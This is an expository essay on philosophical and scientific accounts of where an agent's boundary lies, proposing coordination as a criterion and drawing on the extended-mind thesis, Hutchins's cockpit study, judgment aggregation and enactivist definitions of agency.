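# Where the boundary of a goal-directed system lies: coordination as a criterion for agency

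## What it means to ask where an agent ends

In philosophy, and in the sciences that have adopted the word, an agent is a system that acts to achieve goals. People are the standard example, animals usually count, and some writers include firms, ant colonies and computer programs. An agent's boundary separates what counts as part of it from its environment. People rarely have to think about this boundary, because a person's skin seems to mark it. The boundary is harder to locate when several things work together towards one goal, as a flight crew and its instruments do, or an ant colony and its scent trails.

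No theory of where an agent's boundary lies is generally accepted. Philosophers of action, biologists, cognitive scientists and information theorists have each worked on part of the problem, as have researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. Together, their work suggests that processes belong to the same agent when they coordinate, meaning that they adjust to one another so that they jointly bring about an outcome. Whether this criterion holds up is an open question.

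Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Most people would say that Otto found the address. But one could also say that his brain found it, using his eyes and hands as tools, or that Otto and the notebook found it together, since he couldn't have found it without the notebook. Clark and Chalmers defend a version of the last answer, arguing that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook. They reject as needlessly complicated the rival reading, that he knew only that the notebook held the address. Both readings describe the same movements and the same marks on the page,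 but they place the boundary between Otto and his surroundings differently.

A system is any set of things or processes that someone singles out for study, and its environment is everything else that affects it or that it affects. Otto's notebook is part of the environment if the system is Otto's body, but not if the system is Otto with his notebook. A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards. A task is a specified outcome against which one can judge what several processes contribute. "Get to the museum" is a task, and one can ask how much the notebook contributed to it without first deciding whether the notebook has a goal.

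Coupling is causal influence between two processes, whether or not it serves any outcome. It is very common. Rain that warps the cover of Otto's notebook is an example, though the warping has nothing to do with getting him to the museum. Coordination also requires that the processes adjust to one another and that these adjustments help bring the outcome about. Compensation is a change in one part that makes up for a disturbance to another. If a smudge hides the street number and Otto asks a passer-by, he compensates for the damaged page. It is less obvious whether a page ever adjusts to Otto, as coordination would require.

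### Persistence and plasticity

From the 1940s onwards, a group of biologists, philosophers and cyberneticists (students of control and feedback in animals and machines) tried to explain, without mentioning minds, what it takes for something to have a goal. The best-known accounts, by G. Sommerhoff and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, rest on two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, when a disturbance within a certain range occurs, it makes compensatory changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had made no such change. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, uses the terms slightly differently,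 reserving persistence for holding a course and plasticity for changing course to get round a perturbation.

Nagel's favourite example, the regulation of water in mammals' blood, easily qualifies as goal-directed without our having to suppose that a kidney wants anything. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how mammals keep the water content of their blood at about 90%. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and their combined effect brings the concentration back towards 90%. The system corrects both rises and falls, and continues to do so as the animal goes on drinking and sweating.

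A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if flicked. It is plastic and persistent with respect to resting at the bottom, but almost nobody thinks it has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, because the same is true of pendulums and a vast number of other things that settle into a steady state. Counting them all as goal-directed would avoid the problem, but as Nagel saw, the concept would then apply to nearly every process and no longer distinguish some from others.

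Instead, he proposed an extra condition: the variables that govern the system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces this condition to Sommerhoff and finds it somewhat obscure. Bedau grants that a simple reading of it excludes the marble, but it excludes little else. If a pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, two independent variables, temperature and gravity, govern it, but this does not give it a goal. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces, as the blood has in its kidneys and muscles, does not solve the problem, because a steel bob swinging above a magnet also has two, gravity and magnetism.

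Bedau also rejects the next proposed repair, which matters most for the question of boundaries. It requires a goal-directed system to have restoring variables that are independent but coordinated, which would exclude the magnetic pendulum because gravity and magnetism do not work together. He holds that some complicated equilibrium systems would still qualify, and that the condition would exclude the blood example, because kidneys and muscles each respond directly only to the water in the blood, not to each other. On his view they are no more coordinated than the magnet and gravity.

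Whether that is right depends on what counts as adjusting. When the kidneys remove water faster, the blood's concentration changes, and so does the muscles' response. If indirect adjustment like this counts, the blood system is coordinated after all, but so is the pendulum, because the magnet shifts the bob and gravity's restoring pull depends on where the bob is. If only direct adjustment counts, neither system is coordinated. An account that makes coordination the mark of an agent therefore needs either a definition that separates these two cases or a reason for treating them alike.

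Nagel's last test for goal-directedness depended on the system's own organisation. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, spinning arms throttle the steam when the engine runs too fast. If the governor is detached, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the arrangement of the parts, and not the laws of nature alone, balanced disturbance and correction. Bedau answers that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, because the marble stops coming back if the bowl is shattered. But this answer treats the bowl as part of the system. If the system is the marble alone and the bowl is its environment, nothing in the system's own structure restores the balance, so whether the marble passes Nagel's test depends on where one draws the boundary.

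Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure goal-directedness rather than look for a sharp condition for it. Their persistence score measures how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after a perturbation. Their plasticity score measures how much the entity's path lengthens as it starts further from the goal, compared with the increase for an ideal entity that goes straight to the goal. They applied both scores to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, and a marble would presumably score fairly well. Both scores also require the entity and the goal to be specified in advance, so they cannot be used to identify either.

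All these behavioural definitions have trouble with goals that are never achieved. Tugby repeats an old example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing ever emerges. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it fits catching a bird equally well. Tugby considers appealing to what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, but finds that the obvious ways of making this precise either face counterexamples or become empty. Okasha prefers to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. That may well be the better approach for cats, but it presupposes an answer to what counts as "inside", which is the point in dispute for Otto, who keeps on paper what others keep in their heads.

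### The intentional stance

A different approach starts from how well an observer can predict a system. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will behave as designed, which is how anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, that assumption fails and the observer has to return to the physical stance. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

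Dennett claims that any system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is no further fact to find. His examples include a chess computer that will not take the knight because it would lose a rook, a clam that stays shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He also quotes an electrician who said that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one.

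This does not make goals a matter of taste. In a passage from the essay reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett contrasts an Earthling who predicts people by their beliefs and desires with a Martian who charts their physical paths. He argues that the patterns the Earthling relies on are real and persist through physical perturbations, so the Earthling's predictions depend on the persistence discussed earlier.

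It also lets Dennett escape some objections to other observer-based views. Bedau considers the proposal that a system is goal-directed only if somebody takes an interest in its end state. He objects that caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal, and that undiscovered organisms surely have goals that nobody cares about. Neither objection much weakens a theory about predictability, since an undiscovered organism would be predictable if anyone came across it.

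Portia spiders are a harder case for Dennett. They hunt by making long detours during which they lose sight of their prey, and they seem to scan the terrain and plan a route first. According to Okasha, experiments found that the spiders follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view and do not plan. A belief-and-desire account therefore predicts the detour but explains it incorrectly. Dennett can reply that no sharp line divides real from "as if" belief. Okasha thinks he may be right, but there can still be clear cases of each. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to find goals in behaviour and in a model's internal states, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

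The strategy has trouble locating an agent's boundary because its first step is to decide which object to treat as an agent. We predict that Otto will walk to 53rd Street whether we treat his body as the agent and credit it with a belief about what is in the notebook, or treat Otto and the notebook together as the agent and credit them with a belief about the museum. Predictive success therefore can't determine which of the two is the agent, though simplicity might.

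### What has the goal, what causes the behaviour, what the skin encloses

Much of the confusion about cases like Otto's comes from failing to distinguish what has the goal, what causes the behaviour, and what is inside the physical boundary.

An agent's behaviour can depend on things that do not share its goals. A bacterium swims towards sugar because the concentration of sugar rises in that direction. Lee and McShea describe McShea's earlier proposal that every goal-directed entity moves within a "field" of external conditions that steers it back when it strays. For the bacterium the field is the chemical gradient, and for someone groping for a light switch in the dark it is the wall. Without the field there is no goal-directed behaviour, but nobody thinks that the gradient or the wall has the goal. In discussing cases like Otto's, Clark and Chalmers observe that removing an external component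 lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. But removing the gradient also ruins the bacterium's performance, so being indispensable does not make something part of the agent. To show that an external component is part of the agent, Clark and Chalmers need the further features of their cases, such as interaction in both directions.

Even a complete list of causes would leave out what a goal explains. Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, the cheetah would have done the same. We can explain a given turn by the cheetah's nerves and muscles, or by the fact that catching the gazelle required it. The same kind of goal explains how an amoeba behaves when it hunts smaller organisms, even though it has no nerves or muscles.

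It is harder to say whose goal is being pursued when the system is a machine. Fulda argues that the goals of a thermostat or a guided missile are derivative, because a designer set them, and that only systems that determine their own goals are agents. Tugby reports that theorists in Nagel's tradition disagree and locate the goal in how the machine works now. They note that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm. A warm room may therefore be the thermostat's goal or the goal of the person who set the dial, and the thermostat's wiring is the same in both cases.

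Enclosure is the easiest of the three to observe and probably the least informative. The system that regulates water in the blood lies wholly inside the skin, but most of what the skin encloses is not part of that system. An enclosure may also leave out part of a system. Clark and Chalmers compare a person who rotates a shape with a neural implant and one who rotates it by pressing a button that turns the image on a screen. The two operations have the same structure and differ only in whether they happen inside the skull. Excluding the button for being outside the skull assumes that the system ends at the skull, which is the question at issue.

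### Competing criteria for the boundary

Proposals for drawing the boundary fall into roughly four kinds. The oldest uses physical enclosure and counts whatever lies within a skin, membrane or casing as the agent, so Otto ends at his skin. A second uses statistical independence. It looks for a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, leave nothing more to learn about the inside by observing the outside. A third uses response to consequences and includes the processes that would have run differently if their effects had been different, which covers Otto's choice of street but probably not the ink in his notebook. The coordination criterion includes whatever processes adjust to one another in bringing about the outcome, on either side of the skin, so whether the notebook is part of the agent depends on whether it and Otto adjust to each other.

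## Tasks and goals that no single part has

The case for a criterion that joins several processes into a single agent starts with examples in which several things together accomplish something that none of them accomplishes alone. We wouldn't need such a criterion if every goal and task belonged to one person or organism. One of the most carefully described examples comes from the cockpit of an airliner.

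### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Edwin Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) follows the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 jet as they prepare to land. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with a pilot's licence, had watched crews work on more than 100 airline flights. His account slightly simplifies the procedure in a major airline's manual.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight and can't hold the plane up at landing speeds, so as the plane slows, the crew enlarges them by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each setting of the panels has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight and so differs from one landing to the next. Flying much slower than this minimum may stall the wing, and extending the panels at a much higher speed overloads them. The crew therefore needs to know several speeds accurately at a busy moment.

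One pilot flies the plane while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. Some 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the second pilot reads the plane's weight from a display on the instrument panel and opens a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds. If the display shows 121,600 pounds, the right card is the one for 122,000. It lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees, along with speeds for a few other settings. Each card shows both a weight and its speeds, so the pilot can find the right speeds by matching the weight, without calculating anything. The second pilot then posts the card where both pilots can see it.

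The pilots then mark the speeds on their airspeed dials. Each dial has four small pointers, known as speed bugs, that slide around its edge. The second pilot reads the speeds aloud and sets the pointers on one dial. The flying pilot repeats the numbers and sets the pointers on the other. The speeds are now printed on the card, marked on two dials, and perhaps also stored in both pilots' memories.

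As the plane slows, the needle on the dial moves towards the first pointer. When it gets close, the flying pilot calls the name of the next flap setting. The second pilot checks that the speed is right for it and moves the flap handle to the matching label. Neither pilot has to recall the number 227 or even read it off the dial. A later checklist requires both pilots to compare their pointers with each other's and with the card.

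On the final approach the pilots use a fifth pointer, colored orange, to mark the target speed. At 500 feet the second pilot calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning that the plane is four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet per minute, and then calls out the speed whenever it is more than five knots off. These call-outs spare the flying pilot, who is busy looking at other things, from watching the dial. The base of the orange pointer is about ten knots wide, so the speed is within the limit if the needle points at any part of it. An engineer who worked on a similar dial for Boeing jets told Hutchins that nobody had designed the width for this purpose.

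Hutchins calls the whole process a memory because the cockpit creates a representation, stores it, and later uses it to organise what happens. He thinks it is a mistake to describe the pointers as memory aids for the pilots, as people usually do. Instead of remembering a speed, reading the dial and comparing two numbers, a pilot with pointers only has to see whether the needle is near one of them. The pointers store the speeds and give the pilot a different, easier task, but they don't improve the pilot's own memory. That is why Hutchins says a complete theory of human memory wouldn't explain how the cockpit remembers.

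To land the plane, the pilots need both their memory of what the pointers mean and the values on the dial. They have to remember which flap setting each pointer stands for, since nothing printed on the dial links the two. But someone could know this and still not know where a pointer should be today. One could object that the pilots remember what the pointers mean and the pointers are just pointers, much as one can resist crediting Otto with a belief about the museum, but this overlooks the pilots' need for the values on the dial.

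Hutchins takes the cockpit as his unit of analysis from the start and doesn't try to show that this memory is confined to it. Air traffic controllers also help determine how fast the plane should fly at each point, and a different choice of unit could have included them.

### Doing a task and having a goal

The card, the pointers and the pilots each contribute to the task of remembering the speeds. It is much less clear that the cockpit has the goal of landing safely.

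There is some evidence that the cockpit as a whole has a goal. It keeps the correct speeds despite certain disturbances, which is the kind of persistence that philosophers in Nagel's tradition look for. Hutchins reports that swapping two digits is probably the most common error in reading the card. If a pilot makes this error, the two dials disagree, and the later comparison gives the crew a chance to notice and compensate by resetting a pointer. But the card and the pointers can't correct anything on their own. Every such correction goes through a pilot, and both pilots already want to land safely. The simplest description is that the cockpit as a whole performs the task while each pilot has the goal.

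In *Bioelectric networks*, the biologist Michael Levin gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. The skin cells that touch the lever are not the gut cells that receive the nourishment, so no single cell has experienced both the action and the reward. The memory that links them belongs to the rat. The goal seems to belong to the rat too, because no cell inside it wants to press levers, whereas the two people in the cockpit do want to land.

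So sharing a task doesn't show that several things share a goal. One test is whether any part could have the goal without the others. In the cockpit one plainly could, and in the rat one probably couldn't. Groups of people are difficult cases because their members have opinions and goals of their own, so we can easily treat whatever we attribute to the group as a summary of what its members think.

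### Three judges and two premises

This temptation provably leads to trouble, at least for judgements. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says he is liable if and only if he did a certain thing and had a contractual obligation not to do it. The judges vote as follows.

| | He did it | He was obliged not to | He is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
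| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers often call it the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee the court an answer to every question without contradictions if it counts the judges equally, decides each proposition solely by the votes on that proposition, and applies the same standard to all propositions. For three judges, the reasoning takes only a few lines and starts with how the rule treats a proposition that has two votes out of three.

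If two votes are enough, the court accepts both premises, which imply that he is liable. But "he is not liable" also has two votes, so the court accepts that as well and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the court can't accept that he did it. Since it has to answer every question, it must accept that he *didn't* do it, which has one vote. One vote is then enough for any proposition, including "he is liable", so the court holds him liable for doing something that it says he didn't do. The court therefore can't use a rule that requires the same number of votes for every proposition.

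Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, notes that other theorems soon superseded this one. It also differs from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which concerns groups that rank three or more alternatives. In a second paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit explain that Arrow's theorem doesn't straightforwardly apply to judgements on connected propositions.

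A real court has to give up some requirement, most naturally the one that it decide each proposition only by the votes on that proposition. It could instead vote on the two premises and derive the verdict from the results. In the example, it would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't.

A second court might use the same procedure but have different votes on the premises. Its first judge accepts both premises, while the other two accept the first and reject the second. The votes on liability are the same as in the first court, one for and two against, but the second premise now lacks a majority, so this court finds the defendant not liable. The two courts reach opposite verdicts even though their judges vote identically on liability. This is why List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement on a proposition is not a simple function of its members'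 judgements on the same proposition. Anyone who knows the procedure and all the votes on all three questions can work out the verdict, but the votes on liability alone are not enough.

The theorem doesn't show that a group has goals. *What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin, 2022) reports that List and Pettit, in their later book on group agency, define an agent as a system that has states representing the world and states that motivate it, and that can process both and act on them. The theorem concerns the first kind of state. It shows that, to be consistent, a group may have to hold a view that most of its members reject.

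The judges needn't adjust to one another. Each could post a form to a clerk who applies the procedure, and the verdict would be just as independent of the votes on liability. Nobody would think the three forms and the clerk had a goal. Also, many of the groups List and Pettit have in mind, such as appointment committees and prize juries, receive their task from an outside authority, so the doubt about whose goal a thermostat pursues applies to them too.

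One could extend the argument to groups that vote on propositions about what to do. An appointments committee voting this way might commit itself to a candidate whom most of its members didn't favour. That would bring it closer to having a goal of its own, but adopting a plan is different from pursuing an outcome. A better test is what the committee does if the candidate turns the job down. If it reconvenes and finds someone else, it has the persistence that the court lacks, although each member may want the post filled anyway.

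### Competence in the relations among parts

The way a system's parts have come to affect one another is a more promising place to look for something that belongs to the whole. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that a complete mechanistic description of a system is always possible. He asks whether an organism or a network is more of an agent than its parts, rather than whether it is an agent in some absolute sense.

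He first shows that a part may have no settled role apart from the others. For example, a small artificial neural network might have to switch its output on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Neither input alone carries information about the right answer. Information that several variables give only jointly is called synergy. The network has two intermediate units between the inputs and the output. In one arrangement, the first unit responds to input A without B, the second responds to B without A, and the output comes on if either unit does. In another, the first unit responds if at least one input is on, the second responds unless both are, and the output comes on only if both units do. Both arrangements classify all four training examples correctly.

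A single unit of this kind can compute eight different functions that depend on both inputs, and either of the two units can compute any of the eight in some successful network. So we can't infer what a given unit does from what the network does. The units acquire their roles together during training. If the first drifts slightly towards one role, training pushes the second towards the complementary one. How they divide the roles matters because the two finished networks in Watson's example give the same answer across only half the space of possible inputs. How such a network responds to an unfamiliar input therefore depends on how its units came to divide the work, and we can't explain that division by tracing each unit's history separately.

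Watson can agree that the starting weights and the training together determine the result, and that an explanation covering both could be complete. He claims that this explanation doesn't divide into a separate one for each unit.

That gives the network behaviour of its own, but not yet a goal. In his second step, Watson asks when a system does *better* than its parts would otherwise do, which can require forgoing short-term gains. A ball rolling downhill stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if there is a deeper valley beyond the next rise, because it would first have to go up to get there. An object that climbs in the right direction, and only when the climb leads to a deeper valley, behaves as though it had information about the landscape.

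A system can get stuck above its lowest possible strain when its parts constrain one another. Suppose two neighbouring parts can each be in position L or position R. Each part in L adds one unit of strain, and a mismatch between the two adds three. If both are in L, the total is two. Moving one to R removes one unit but adds three, so the total rises to four. If the other follows, the total falls to zero. But if each part moves only when its own move would reduce the total, both will stay in L.

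Watson describes experiments in which networks learn to escape such traps without a designer or a teacher. Each network's connections encode a larger problem of the same kind. The network settles into an arrangement, an occasional shock scrambles it, and it settles again, usually into a different one. Meanwhile its connections slowly change by Hebbian learning, which strengthens whatever correlations occur between units, so arrangements that the network visits often become easier to reach. When the constraints are simple, for instance between pairs of units, more starting points tend to lead to better arrangements, so the network visits those more often. After enough repetitions, it finds good solutions more reliably than at first. On the way to a better arrangement, it sometimes passes through ones that satisfy the original constraints less well.

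The same thing happens in a model of a social network whose members are self-interested. They can't change the conflicts of interest among them, but each can give some relationships more attention than others, and does so only when this benefits itself. Under some conditions, the group's total benefit ends up higher than it could get before, sometimes after a temporary fall, although no member aims to raise the total. According to Watson, the knowledge that makes this possible lies in the learned relationships.

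This is an attractive account of how a *competence* can belong to a whole, but it explains less well how a goal can. The solutions count as better only because Watson has assumed what the parts are trying to do, whether that is rolling downhill or increasing their own benefit. He admits this, and compares it to robbing Peter to pay Paul. He also admits that dividing the system into different parts, or giving them different goals, could make the agency of the whole appear or disappear. Watson therefore measures how well a whole serves the goals of its parts, once somebody has chosen the parts and specified their goals.

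Some philosophers and biologists doubt that biology needs a notion of agency. *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* argues that claims for an agency that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain are theoretically unsound and lack empirical support. This criticism applies less to Watson than to others, because he grants that physical mechanisms could produce everything his systems do. But if they do, critics can fairly ask what the word "agency" adds to a description of a network that has learned to solve problems.

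### Larger structures that direct what is inside them

While Watson builds up from the parts, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea start with larger structures that direct the smaller things inside them. Their *Agency as Internal Control* develops the theory of fields that McShea first proposed for cases such as a bacterium in a chemical gradient.

Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle. After collecting a ball of dung, the beetle has to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. It travels in a straight line over stones and through grass, guided by polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles couldn't find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that the beetle's brain and muscles are necessary for the behaviour but can't guide it. On their view, the light directs the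 beetle, because only the light indicates which way to go.

Babcock and McShea see no reason to credit the light with desires, and there is a further reason to attribute the goal of escaping to the beetle. The same sky can guide two beetles in opposite directions, and it is there whether or not a beetle has any dung to protect. Changing the pattern of light would change the beetle's path, but changing the beetle might stop it from trying to leave at all. The beetle uses the light to steer, but something about the beetle itself makes getting away matter.

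Their other main example is less one-sided. In a growing embryo, cells move and change type under the guidance of morphogenetic fields, which are large chemical gradients that surround many cells. If a cell strays, signals from the gradient nudge it back. No single cell contains information about where it should go for the sake of the whole embryo. Yet the cells themselves secrete the chemicals that form the gradient, so they shape the field that directs them.

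This difference seems to matter more than size. The beetle adjusts to the sky without affecting it. In the embryo, cells and gradients affect each other in ways that help produce a properly formed body, so it makes sense to attribute the outcome to both together. Babcock and McShea's notion of control doesn't distinguish the two cases. Following a definition that Dennett drew from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, they say that A controls B if and only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. By this standard, the sky controls the beetle just as the gradient controls the cell.

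They distinguish being goal-directed from being an agent. Something is an agent to the extent that the fields directing it are inside it. If a current drags a swimmer away from the beach, her movement is goal-directed in their broad sense, but she is not acting as an agent. She is acting as an agent if she swims away to escape noisy children near the shore, because the wish for quiet that directs her muscles is part of her.

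They accept the odd consequence that a beetle wandering aimlessly with its eyes covered has more agency than one that follows the sky, because nothing outside the first beetle is directing it. They argue that organisms do best when they give up some of their agency to their surroundings. But most people who ask whether something is an agent want to know how well it pursues goals, and a measure that rises as an animal loses the ability to reach its goal doesn't measure that.

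Babcock and McShea also need to know where the individual ends before they can say which fields are inside it. They acknowledge that this is hard for insect colonies, where the colony may be the agent and a single ant mostly a part of it. A scent trail is outside the ant but arguably inside the colony, so the same trail would reduce the ant's agency and add to the colony's. They regard the unclear boundary as harmless because agency comes in degrees, but moving the boundary also changes which thing the trail makes more of an agent.

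### Agents that consist of agents

Field theory doesn't require a whole and its parts to be the same sort of thing, since a field of light can direct a beetle without being an agent. By contrast, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a good theory should represent the whole and the parts with the same type of mathematical object. He is interested in what he calls hierarchical agency, where both levels are usefully described as agents, as with a corporation and its departments or a state and its citizens.

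If we model employees as agents with beliefs and goals, and their firm as a contract between them, we can describe what an employee wants but not whether the firm wants the same thing, because a contract has no goals. If the firm and the employee are objects of the same type, we can compare their goals and also treat the firm as a part of something larger. Kulveit also wants the levels to be able to hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a firm tries to make its employees more loyal. He hopes for something that would do for such systems what game theory did for conflict and cooperation, but says he doesn't have it yet.

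A reader responded with a small model that shows why a group of agents needn't itself be an agent. In the model, a choice is purposeful if some beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Two players can each show heads, show tails or flip a coin. Each wants to match the other, but believes that the other will see through any fixed choice and show the opposite. Flipping the coin is then the best choice for each player, so both flips are purposeful.

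Now treat the pair as one agent that chooses for both players. If it flips both coins, it gets each of the four combinations of heads and tails a quarter of the time, so the value of flipping is the average of the four values. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so at least one fixed combination is at least as good as flipping. No preferences could therefore make flipping both coins the single best choice, so the pair doesn't act with a purpose even though each player does. If both players simply show heads, however, the pair's choice can be purposeful too.

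The model also shows that Kulveit's requirement lets us ask the same question about the players and the pair, but that the answer still depends on what they do. To decide which real groups to treat as agents, Kulveit relies on Dennett's test of whether doing so helps us predict them. His approach therefore has the same difficulty as Dennett's, which is that somebody must first choose an object to predict.

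Enactivists reject that starting point. Their school of cognitive science explains minds by the way living things produce and maintain themselves, and they think a real agent must mark itself off from its surroundings without an observer's help. In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, Stapleton and Froese (2015) ask whether any group could do this. They use three conditions for agency from earlier enactivist work. An agent must be an individual in its own right. Its interactions with the environment must come more from within it than from outside. And it must act to meet its own needs, in the sense that it would cease to exist if they went unmet. A bacterium meets all three conditions, since it builds its own boundary and swims towards the sugar that keeps it alive.

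On this view, a collection of software programs that pursue goals set by their designers isn't a collective agent, however well the programs cooperate, because neither the programs nor the collection has needs of its own. In a well-known simulation of birds, realistic flocking emerges if every bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays close to the centre of the flock. Stapleton and Froese allow that such a flock might satisfy the first two conditions but think it fails the third, because the flock exists whenever the birds follow the rules and not otherwise, so it can never be doing badly and act to recover.

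That argument relies heavily on the simulation. A real flock may scatter when a hawk attacks and then close up again, and we can't tell from the simulation's three rules whether this counts as the flock's recovery or only as many birds seeking safety.

Stapleton and Froese are more sympathetic to colonies of ants, bees and termites. The insects are so specialised that they can't survive alone, and chemical markers distinguish members from outsiders. What the insects do affects the colony's temperature and food supply, which in turn change what the insects do in ways that keep the colony alive. This mutual adjustment serves an outcome, and it is the best evidence so far of a group-level goal.

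Lewis-Martin replies to the doubt by applying the enactivists' own standard to human institutions. He calls a system autonomous if its processes actively produce and sustain it, and it would run down if any of them stopped. A system can meet this standard without a skin or other physical boundary. He argues that corporations, universities and political parties are genuine agents by this standard, but that reading groups and couples are not, because what they do depends on intentions that their members share. A cockpit presumably fails as well. Its crew and instruments together remember the plane's speeds, but nothing they do keeps them together as a system once the plane has landed.

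Lewis-Martin offers two pieces of evidence that a corporation's goals aren't just those of its members. Apple carried on without fundamental change when Steve Jobs died, and employees sometimes go on strike, which would make no sense if they and the firm wanted the same thing. Strikes show that the firm's goal isn't the employees', but it could still be the owners'. Apple's continuity shows that it didn't depend on one leader, but Jobs's successors may have wanted much the same things. A clearer case would be a firm that kept pursuing an outcome nobody in it wanted, and kept finding ways round the obstacles.

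Another question is what belongs to the firm. Lewis-Martin points out that a business needs customers as an organism needs food, and that neither is part of the thing that needs it. But if the customers stopped buying, the firm would fail, as it would if its staff stopped working. To keep the customers out, he has to say that the firm produces its staff's work but not its customers' buying. Advertising makes this harder to maintain, since a firm that advertises successfully produces some of the demand it depends on.

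## Whether the boundary must be settled before the goal

To say what goal a firm has, we seem to need to know first whether its customers are part of it. Several of the accounts discussed so far also require the boundary to be settled first. Lee and McShea's scores apply to an entity that has already been specified, and Dennett's strategy begins with the choice of an object to predict. If the boundary must always be settled before the goal, coordination can't show where an agent ends. We can't tell coordination from mere coupling until we know which outcome the processes serve, and we couldn't identify that outcome without already knowing the agent's boundary.

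### The argument for starting with the boundary

The argument assumes that a goal must belong to something, and that this thing must differ from its surroundings, or there would be nothing in particular to have the goal. So wherever there is a goal, there is also a boundary. To show that we must settle the boundary *first*, the argument also needs the premise that we can't find out what a goal is without knowing whose it is.

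Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde defend a version of this argument in *Defining Agency*, where they proposed the three conditions that Stapleton and Froese apply to flocks and colonies. They think most definitions of an agent describe how it senses, acts or pursues goals, but take for granted that there is an agent to do so. Their own definition first requires that the system be an individual, and only then that it be the source of its interactions with its surroundings and follow a norm of its own.

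Parkinson's tremors meet the first two conditions, since the person is an individual and moves her own arm, but they fail the third. The tremor follows no norm of hers, so it isn't an action. When a cat warms her kittens, the warmth meets their need, but the cat is the one acting. In both cases, we can tell which condition fails only because we already know which body is whose. A gas in a container fails all three, because the container sets its limits and there is no individual to act or need anything. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore treat individuality as a precondition for the other two.

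They make a similar point about divers. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, since gravity and the air govern both. The diver acts because her muscles changed how she interacts with the environment, from standing on solid ground to falling freely. That makes her the source of the change only if the muscles are part of her.

At least some agents must draw their own boundaries. An observer can group things into a system, as when we call a table, a pen, a lamp and a computer a workplace, although no process in them makes them a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues object to drawing every agent's boundary this way, because the observer is also an agent. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need a second observer, who would need a third, and so on without end.

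They define an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the network. A bacterium's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together. The bacterium also depends on sugar, but the sugar doesn't depend on the bacterium, so it belongs to the environment. They count an individual as an agent if it also changes how it interacts with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes.

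Under this definition, the order is less strict than the argument implies. The organisation that separates the bacterium from the water also determines what is good or bad for it, since some conditions keep the network going and others destroy it. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an agent maintains itself as an individual through its actions. A bacterium that stops finding food soon loses its boundary, so the boundary and the successful pursuit of food depend on each other.

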